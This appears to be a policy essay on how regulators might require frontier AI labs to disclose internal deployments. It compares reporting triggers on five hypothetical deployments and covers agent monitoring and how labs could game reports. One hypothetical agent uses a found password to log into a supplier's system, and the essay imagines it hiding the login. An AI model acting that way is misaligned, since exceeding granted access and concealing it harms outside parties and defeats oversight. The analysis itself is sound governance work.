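ARI returned to the subject in October. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) describes a proposal to make major developers disclose whether and how much they use their own AI to develop new models.

### Reports tied to a safety case

ARI's trigger measures how much research a lab has automated, but the danger also depends on how closely the lab supervises that research. Delaney and colleagues instead propose that developers report within 14 days when a safety case no longer holds. Their proposal covers internal systems that are riskier than the developer's released ones because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards, or were trained in a way that makes their goals harder to check. If only part of the safety case has failed, the report can be limited to that part.

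The trigger proposed by Delaney and colleagues seems to match the risk better than those in the other proposals, but it has some gaps. They treat adding a single new tool to an assessed system as a minor change that doesn't by itself bring the system into scope. That is reasonable for a calculator or a search engine, but it would be a mistake for a tool that lets the system edit training code, which could change the opportunity for harm more than months of further training.

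The comparison with released systems creates another gap. After a lab releases a model with strong hacking ability, its next internal model, equally good at hacking, may fall outside the scope because it adds nothing to the risk the lab has already created. The standard therefore loosens as released models become more capable, although a lab wouldn't release a dangerous model just to avoid reporting.

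Whether a change triggers a report also depends on how precise the developer's claims are. A claim that a model can't complete certain hacking tasks is clearly false once the model completes them, while a claim that overall safeguards are adequate may never be disproved. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about missing capabilities to fail first as models improve, so labs will rely more on monitoring and on evidence that a model isn't inclined to cause harm, which are harder to disprove. They partly address this by asking developers to include the strongest counterarguments to their conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out.

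Charnock and colleagues want labs to report every 90 days or at each significant change, and suggest using the safety case to define "significant". They also say a lab should report any new privileged task, even if it thinks the old safety case covers that task. For example, the lab would tell the regulator if a model that used to write code started generating training data. This would fill much of the gap that the tool exemption leaves.

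They list about 15 questions for labs to answer and would start with four that offer a lot of information for little burden:

- Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones in the areas that matter?
- What safety measures apply to internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods?

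Only the last question requires a number. A lab could answer the others with paragraphs that hardly change from one quarter to the next, much as companies do with their AI risk warnings. The longer list includes some more specific questions, such as how long models typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days). The researchers considered asking how many internal deployments are active at any time, but gave that a lower priority. A regulator might rank it higher, because it would need to know that a system exists before asking about it.

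Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the written record could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic, since a record deters lying only if someone is likely to check it. The auditors in Gujarat also left a written record, and still made up many of their readings.

### Congress and the labs

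The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language to the bill on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

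By early December there were three main proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in ways that matter for internal use:

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely consequence for internal use |
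| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Much would depend on what the reports and evaluations cover |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval could come after weeks of internal use, and a model that a lab never releases might not need it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could see internal use without waiting for a report |

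Evaluators inside a lab would reduce the need for a trigger, although they would still need rules on what to pass on and how quickly. The idea has support beyond the SAFE AI Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), the senator behind the MONITOR Act, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them. In a letter to Senate leaders the same month, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

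Separately, the White House is working on incident reporting. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and asked one official, Emil Michael, to set up ways to report incidents.

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. What a lab publishes about itself is probably better evidence than its blueprint of what it can tolerate disclosing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates its computing power. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable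 to that of its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. This goes further than any state law requires, but Anthropic can end the arrangement or change what it measures because it has no legal duty to continue.

### Can anyone measure research automation?

All the proposals that involve research automation assume that a lab can measure it. Chan and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a set of measures, each of which can mislead in a different way, and Delaney and colleagues include several of them in their list.

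| Measure | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- |
| Share of software tasks that a model can solve in the company's own code | Someone must decide what counts as one task, and how much human help is too much |
| Computing power for experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with those that people did | Many experiments mix the two |
| Spending on running models for research, compared with researchers' salaries | It falls when models become cheaper to run, even if they do more work |
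| Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given performance | It reflects people's ideas as well as AI's |
| Performance of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | The tasks may not resemble real research |
| Staff surveys about productivity | Answers depend on the wording and on who responds |

According to 吕, Anthropic classified its research work using a six-level scale of AI autonomy from Epoch AI, a research organisation. At level 3, AI and people collaborate. At level 4, a person sets a broad goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise and make the final decisions. For example, when a data pipeline fails overnight, an engineer can give Claude the error report and tell it to fix the problem. In August 2026, 26 percent of Anthropic's research work was at level 4 and more than 90 percent was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5,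 which is full autonomy.

The 26 percent figure in the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, depends on how reviewers classify the work. At least 64 percent of the work was at level 3, just below the level that counts as leading. If a more generous reviewer moved a tenth of that work up to level 4, the figure would be above 32 percent. Anthropic accepts that the boundary is subjective, and that comparing labs would require a common method and outside verification. If the company applied the scale consistently, the rise from under 1 percent in six months is too large for such differences in judgement to explain. The measure therefore seems good enough to detect a large change within one lab, but not to rank labs.

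The oversight figures are easier to audit because they come from logs. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's internal platform at any moment, and in August they made more than a billion decisions. A monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about 0.002 percent, or roughly 20,000. Each week, a second system flagged about 100,000 conversations after the fact, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. These numbers don't measure how often people checked the agents' work in other ways, such as ordinary code review. But a regulator could compare them from quarter to quarter, and a sudden drop in the number of conversations reaching human reviewers would be a good reason to contact the company.

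Measuring what automation achieves is much harder. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's study of research at Anthropic in November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the speedup was probably mostly due to AI's own contribution. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research in the spring was a doubling, so even METR, with access to the company, couldn't have settled whether progress was above or below it. A trigger based on acceleration would depend on the judgment of whoever made the estimate, whereas computing power and review rates leave records.

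In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every workload in a database, along with its chip-hours and details such as its type, user and model. The company would then publish how much of its computing power went to improving capabilities. They argue that this basic method wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points, a reported rise from 20 to 25 percent of computing power could be due to error alone, but a rise to 40 percent could not. A regulator would therefore have to set its material-change threshold well above the error.

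### Secrets, racing and cost

Labs can object that these reports would reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues agree that competitors could learn about a new training run from some details long before release. They suggest keeping public summaries general, giving such details to regulators first, and publishing them after a short delay. ARI would make nearly everything confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. These protections seem sufficient for reports to regulators. Anthropic voluntarily published the share of its research computing power that went to safety (about 6 percent in one week of July), which suggests that rough proportions aren't very sensitive.

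At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants nearly all AI research to be open. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the group's plan for an agreement between the United States and China under which everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs. That would end trade secrets in the field. The group accepts this loss because openness would let each side confirm that the other isn't racing ahead. The proposal therefore makes sense only as part of such an agreement, not as a rule for one country's labs.

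Security is a stronger objection, because a report on how a lab monitors its agents could teach an attacker how to avoid the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues consider it fairly safe to describe the methods that shape a model's behaviour, but not the safeguards that catch violations. Delaney and colleagues would put insider-threat information in a separate confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read the reports, which is a good reason to keep them out of training data and off systems that agents can search. A regulator holding every lab's reports would also be an attractive target, but it could reduce that risk by asking how much activity a monitor covers and leaving the monitor's exact rules at the lab.

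Disclosure could also speed up a race between labs. If a company reveals that it has moved a third of its computing power to automated research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk small overall, but would still keep such figures confidential where they might make the race worse. When there are only a few labs, even an average can reveal information about competitors. Suppose a regulator reports that AI does 30 percent of research on average across five labs. A lab that knows its own figure is 20 percent can work out that the other four average 32.5 percent. Publication might also help, since 吕 expects Anthropic's figures to put pressure on competitors to publish theirs. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

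There is also little evidence on **cost**. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate it, but expect most of the work to come at the start, when a lab lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse evaluations and the summaries that state laws already require. If a lab needed ten people at $500,000 each a year, the $5 million total would be 5 percent of the training budget of the smallest developer ARI's plan covers, and 0.1 percent for one that spends $5 billion. The demand on safety staff's time may be a larger problem. If significant changes happen almost every week, staff could spend their time writing reports instead of testing models, and Charnock and colleagues worry that companies would rush the reports. A short notice within days, with the full analysis left to the next quarterly report, would avoid much of this.

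## Six threshold designs applied to the same internal deployments

Existing disclosure rules use different criteria. Securities law uses importance to investors, cyber rules mostly use damage or intrusion, California's incident list mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the criterion in the EU's Code is whether a safety justification still holds.

Each approach suggests a trigger for reporting internal deployments. Any trigger looks good on the case it was designed for, so a fairer test is to apply several triggers to the same deployments, including a deployment that doesn't need to be disclosed.

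### Five deployments and six triggers

Imagine a lab with annual revenue of $5 billion. Its best released model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and solves 30 percent of a standard set of hacking tasks. The lab has five internal deployments:

- A *reviewed assistant*, which is the released model. It drafts code for engineers, and a person reviews every change.
- A *training-code agent*, which is a fine-tuned variant of the released model. The fine-tuning took 1 percent as much compute as the original training. The agent edits the code that trains the next model, and nobody reviews 40 percent of its changes.
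- A *hacking model*, which is new and unreleased and solves 70 percent of the hacking tasks. Ten security staff use it to look for flaws in copies of the lab's software, on computers with no outside connection. Its training run took 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and another model used 0.4 × 10^26 more to generate its training data.
- A *research assistant*, which suggests experiments but can't run them. The lab upgrades it every week for 13 weeks. Each upgrade raises its score on a set of AI research tasks by 3 percent, and the lab calls each one immaterial. The gains compound, so the score ends about 47 percent higher.
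- A *straying agent*, which is supposed to update internal documents. It comes across a supplier's password, logs in to the supplier's system and reads some files. It changes nothing and injures no one.

A safety regulator would want to know about the last four deployments. The reviewed assistant is ordinary engineering, so a good trigger should exclude it.

The results depend on exactly how each trigger is written, so here are the versions to test:

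| Trigger | What requires a report |
| --- | --- |
| Compute plus company size | A company with revenue above $500 million starts using a model trained with more than 10^26 operations; a fine-tuned version counts as new only if the extra training exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Measured capability | A model solves more than half of a fixed set of hacking or AI research tasks |
| Measured use | A system can reach training code, model weights, monitoring tools or other organisations' computers, and people review less than 90% of what it does there |
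| Materiality standard | There is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable safety regulator would consider a fact important |
| Incident severity | An event causes death, injury or over $1 billion in damage, or a model deceives the lab in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Invalidated safety case | A change or event makes a claim in the lab's safety case false |

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed the 15 percent figure for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards a model's total compute. A June 2026 House bill takes the second approach and would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

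The lab's safety case covers all its internal systems. It claims that people review nearly all changes to training code, that no model solves more than half of the hacking tasks, that agents can't log in to outside systems, and that internal systems give researchers only "modest" help.

### What each trigger catches

The table assumes a lab that never lies but resolves every real doubt in its own favour. "Unclear" means both sides would have a respectable argument, so this lab wouldn't report.

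| Trigger | Reviewed assistant | Training-code agent | Hacking model | Research assistant | Straying agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Ideal result* | *Missed* | *Caught* | *Caught* | *Caught* | *Caught* |
| Compute plus company size | Caught | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| Measured capability | Missed | Missed | Caught | Unclear | Missed |
| Measured use | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Unclear |
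| Materiality standard | Missed | Unclear | Caught | Unclear | Unclear |
| Incident severity | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Invalidated safety case | Missed | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Caught |

The safety-case trigger performs best and the incident-severity trigger performs worst. The compute trigger definitely catches only one deployment, which did not need to be disclosed. No trigger reliably catches the weekly upgrades.

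**Compute.** The hacking model crosses the threshold only if its total includes the compute another model used to generate data for it. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations with that compute and 0.8 × 10^26 without it. The training-code agent and the research assistant both start from a model the lab has already reported, and their extra training is far below 15 percent.

**Capability.** If the research assistant started at 40 percent of the research tasks, it would pass half in week 8. If it started at 30 percent, it would finish at 44 percent and never trigger a report, despite improving by the same proportion. The trigger misses the training-code agent because the danger comes from what the agent can change, not from its test scores. Scores can also understate its skill. Kwon and Casper point out that training a model on the company's own code can make it much better at navigating internal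 systems, which a general test may not measure.

**Use.** It is unclear whether this threshold covers the straying agent, because "can reach" could mean the access the lab granted or the access the agent actually had. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) suggests that labs keep a list of which actions their AI systems may take and how much human approval each action needs. Such a list would show that this agent had no permission to enter the supplier's system. A rule should cover actual access, though a lab can report that only after discovering it. The threshold doesn't cover the hacking model, because that model has no sensitive access. Its lack of access counts in the lab's favour but wouldn't help if someone stole the model.

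**Materiality.** Three cells are unclear because a sensible lawyer could argue against disclosure in each case. The lab could call its missing human reviews unimportant because automated tests might check every change that people don't review. Each weekly upgrade is small compared with the previous version, and the standard doesn't specify whether the lab must also compare it with the last reported version, as SEC staff require for accounting errors. A single harmless login could be a fluke. Anthropic thought similar cases worth publishing in July 2026, which is some evidence that a reasonable regulator would care, but its decision wouldn't bind another lab.

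**Incidents.** The incident trigger misses the straying agent because its login caused no harm. If the agent had deleted the record of the login, the lab would have to consider whether the deception category applied, but it could argue that hiding one login doesn't materially increase catastrophic risk. Adding "unauthorised access to another organisation's system" to the list would make the login reportable either way.

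**Safety case.** It is unclear whether the upgrades trigger disclosure, because nobody can say when help stops being "modest". The other three deployments do trigger it, because each contradicts a specific claim in the safety case. If the lab had instead written that it "maintains appropriate oversight of its agents", this trigger would lose most of its advantage.

Other cut-offs would change some results. If the measured-use trigger applied only when people review less than 50 percent of an agent's changes, it would miss the training-code agent, because people review 60 percent of its changes. Even so, compute and visible harm, the two triggers easiest to check from outside, do worst. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an AI researcher who expected this problem with limits on automated research: "The more concrete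 your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk.

### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

Compute thresholds became popular because they combine several advantages that no other single number has. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability. Training compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

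The correlation weakens when developers find other ways to improve a model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute each of several methods could save.

| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | A model that would need 2 × 10^26 operations from scratch might need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reusing an existing model, for example by training a new one on its output | Up to about 10 times | 0.2 × 10^26 |
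| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20–76% | 0.48–1.6 × 10^26 |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than is optimal when the model runs | About 100 times | 0.02 × 10^26 |

These are rough estimates from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. But each method could take a model from twice the 10^26 threshold to below it. The estimates date from early 2025, and labs have had nearly two years since then to improve the methods.

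The last method, spending more on running the model (inference), matters most for internal use. It is expensive for a product with millions of customers, because every answer costs more, but a lab can afford it much more easily for a few hundred important research problems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging approach, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

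Fine-tuning is a smaller loophole for general ability but a serious one for particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos found that it improved overall performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it used 14.4 percent of the original compute, so they proposed a 15 percent threshold. But they also show three model families that improved with less than 10 percent, including one fine-tuned for mathematics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A 15 percent threshold would therefore exclude most fine-tuning, even when it made a model much better at one dangerous task.

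OpenAI's o1-mini is an example of this problem. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047 with its 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the threshold.

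It has also become hard to say what counts as training compute. A failed run that restarts from a saved copy repeats some of its computation. An experimental method may use a lot of compute without improving anything. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all its daily work might count as training. If a large model invents a more efficient design for a small one, it is unclear whether the small one should have the same status as the large one. A legislature could settle each of these cases, but every rule would give developers a new boundary to work around.

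A compute threshold can also cover too much. In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations and no known model above 10^26. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks made this objection in October 2026 to a bill with a 10^25 threshold. He said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. Raising the threshold would help those start-ups, but it would also exempt more models like o1-mini.

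Ansari concludes that training compute is still a useful first screen but can't govern what happens after training. That seems right, and it suggests using compute to decide which companies a law covers, but not which deployments those companies must report. Lawmakers would still have to update the compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised them to be ready to replace the metric as well as change the threshold's value.

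### Thresholds based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead. In their example, a law covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI labs with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of something the bank does. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because its manufacturer changes a procedure. This difference is why US law often regulates banks as companies but approves drugs one at a time. Internal AI systems are like bank products in this respect because the lab can change their permissions or safeguards at any time.

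This approach also covers risks that no single model creates. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. Dozens of small models could work together as one powerful system, although none would cross a compute threshold alone. A threshold based on annual spending also needs updating less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

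The obvious way around a spending threshold is to divide the company. A lab that spends $1.8 billion could split its research between two subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, a split would be easy to notice. Relabelling costs would be harder to notice. A lab could classify $300 million of research as product engineering, and an inspector would need to know a good deal about the work to dispute it.

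They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous models become cheap, companies well below $1 billion will build them. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the leading companies would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules.

A company threshold's main limitation for disclosure is that it determines who must report but not what they must report. All five deployments in the example belong to one lab, so the lab's revenue or spending can't distinguish between them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, plus a separate report when a company makes a major decision likely to involve "a substantial capability gain" or a substantial added risk of severe harm. Their approach avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, but someone still has to judge which gains and risks are substantial.

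Lawmakers can also combine company and model thresholds, as SB 53 and ARI's blueprint do.

### How a lab could game each trigger

A lab that wanted to avoid reporting would look for the part of the trigger that it controls.

| Trigger | Likeliest way to game it | Best countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute plus company size | Build on an existing model, or count compute narrowly | A basic inventory of all internal deployments, whatever their compute |
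| Measured capability | Test rarely, late or without much effort | Random audits in which outsiders rerun the tests |
| Measured use | Approve changes without reading them | Random audits of approved changes |
| Materiality standard | Divide a large change into small ones | Adding up all changes since the last report |
| Incident severity | Take a long time to decide how serious an event was | A clock that starts when any employee discovers the event |
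| Invalidated safety case | Write claims too vague to disprove | A rule that each claim must name a result that would disprove it, with random audits of those results |

A capability trigger may do harm even if no one lies. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties bring a developer under a law, the developer has a reason not to investigate them. The public currently depends on the labs for much of what it knows about those properties, so a badly designed trigger could leave everyone knowing less. A fixed testing schedule helps, but a lab could still give the model too little time or poor tools. An outside team has to rerun some of the tests to detect this.

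Nominal review is probably the most realistic way to game a measured-use trigger, because it can happen without any plan to deceive. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers made fewer comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If an engineer approves 300 changes in one morning, a lab could truthfully report that a person approved all of them.

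One proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which tests whether people understand the work. An independent auditor picks an important experiment or change and questions the people responsible, who can't use AI to answer. At least one of them has to understand each key part of the design and how it behaves, though nobody has to explain everything that happens inside the model. If they fail, the lab must pause the work until they can explain it. Nobody seems to have tried this at a frontier lab, so its cost and effect are uncertain. A regulator could use a milder version to check the review figures in a lab's reports without stopping any work.

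A small random audit can detect a widespread problem. If 5 percent of approved changes had no real review, an auditor who examined 60 of them at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the lab chose the 60, the auditor might find none. Small samples are much worse at finding rare problems. If only one change in 1,000 lacked a real review, the same random audit would have about a 6 percent chance of finding one.

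The lab also writes its own safety case, so how much a regulator should rely on that case depends partly on the lab's record of keeping promises. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its safety commitments over the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding standards, so it has a reason to judge the labs harshly. Still, a lab that can freely rewrite its claims can remove one just before a new system makes it false. The regulator should therefore compare each system with the old claims as well as the new ones.

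A lab could leave a system out of its inventory, but that is riskier for the lab than calling a change minor, because the omission is a plain factual error. Every model needs chips to run, so an auditor could also compare the inventory with the lab's computing records and ask about any work that doesn't match an entry.

### When it pays to report

In a simple model, a lab reports when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the cost of reporting. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The other figures in this table are invented.

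| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Cost of reporting | Does reporting pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor upgrade | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Hacking model, in a public report | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $5 million | No |
| The same, with random audits | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 | $5 million | No |
| The same, with audits and a confidential report | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
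| The same, with a public report, no audits and a larger penalty | 10% | $60 million | $6 million | $5 million | Yes |

The second row is the most worrying. Reporting the hacking model publicly could delay a product, alarm customers or help a competitor, so it costs the lab far more than reporting a minor upgrade. A flat penalty therefore gives the lab the least incentive to report the facts that matter most. Even certain detection wouldn't change its decision, because the $1 million penalty is less than the $5 million cost of reporting.

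A legislature can raise the penalty, raise the chance of detection or make reporting cheaper, and the results in the table favour doing more than one. Audits alone fail in the third row, but they work when the report goes only to the regulator, because the lab then avoids the cost of bad publicity. ARI's promise not to penalise a truthful disclosure would reduce the cost of reporting further. Larger penalties also work, and $60 million is only 1.2 percent of this lab's revenue. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that grow with revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company complies internally, or personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their systems.

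However, a penalty for hiding known facts can encourage a lab not to discover them, so large fines need to come with a duty to test and to search logs. The model is also too simple, and can predict too little reporting or too much. Some labs will report because their staff think it is right, or because they expect a leak to damage them more than a fine would. Others may underestimate the chance of detection, as people often do when nobody has yet paid a penalty. The calculations are most useful for identifying penalties that are clearly too small.

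### A layered design and its cost

Since each trigger misses something important, a regulator could combine three kinds of report. The first is an inventory that lists every internal deployment, what it can reach, who uses it and how much of its work people review. It requires almost no judgement about importance. The second is a quarterly report that compares each system with the last one reported and gives any test results. The third is a short material-change report, due within a few days of discovering that a system has crossed a capability or use threshold, reached an outside system without permission, or contradicted the safety case.

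The reviewed assistant would then take up one line in the inventory. The training-code agent, the hacking model and the straying agent would each require a material-change report. The weekly upgrades might not, but the quarterly report would still show the 47 percent gain. That report could arrive up to three months after the upgrades began.

The following cost figures are only guesses, based on the assumptions that the lab has 200 internal deployments and that an hour of staff or auditor time costs $250.

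| Part of the design | Work each year | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | 200 entries, updated quarterly, one hour each time | 800 | $200,000 |
| Quarterly reports | 4 reports, 400 hours each | 1,600 | $400,000 |
| Material-change reports | 20 reports, 40 hours each | 800 | $200,000 |
| Random audits | 60 changes a quarter, two hours each | 480 | $120,000 |
| Total | | 3,680 | $920,000 |

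A single compute threshold would be much cheaper. If the lab started using three models a year above 10^26 operations and spent 40 hours reporting each one, it would pay $30,000. The layered design costs about 30 times as much, but that is still less than 0.02 percent of the lab's revenue. In the five test cases, the compute threshold produced one unnecessary report and no report that a regulator could count on receiving, so the $890,000 saving doesn't seem worthwhile.

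A better single-line rule would make the comparison closer. A rule that required a report whenever a system could change training code without full human review would be short, clear and relevant to the risk. It would catch the training-code agent, and a small agency could probably start enforcing it within months. However, it would miss the hacking model and the weekly upgrades, and labs would soon learn which permissions to avoid. It is a reasonable first rule for a state that can't yet staff a larger program, but it would be weak as a permanent one.

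The regulator's workload is a stronger argument against layers than the lab's costs. With five such labs, the regulator would receive 20 quarterly reports and 100 material-change reports a year, or about ten a month. A small expert team could read those. If each lab filed 200 change reports instead of 20 to protect itself, the total would rise to 1,020, and the important ones would be easy to miss. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors note that California still has to decide how to sort incident information. A one-page notice with a few fixed questions would help staff decide quickly which cases need a full report.

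The inventory could also become unmanageable. Kwon and Casper note that one internal system can split into many variants that change separately. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any moment in 2026, and a list of them all would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Each entry should therefore cover all copies that share the same model, permissions and review rules. The lab would add an entry when any of these changed.

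Developers may incur some of the auditing cost anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could also check inventories and review samples, although the Gujarat experiment suggests they would report more candidly if the labs didn't choose and pay them.

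For a small company with revenue of $50 million, however, the same $920,000 would be nearly 2 percent of revenue. Its cost would be lower because it would have fewer systems, and a company threshold could exempt it from the quarterly reports and routine audits. An inventory of 20 deployments would cost it about $20,000 a year on the same assumptions and would at least let the regulator know which systems exist.
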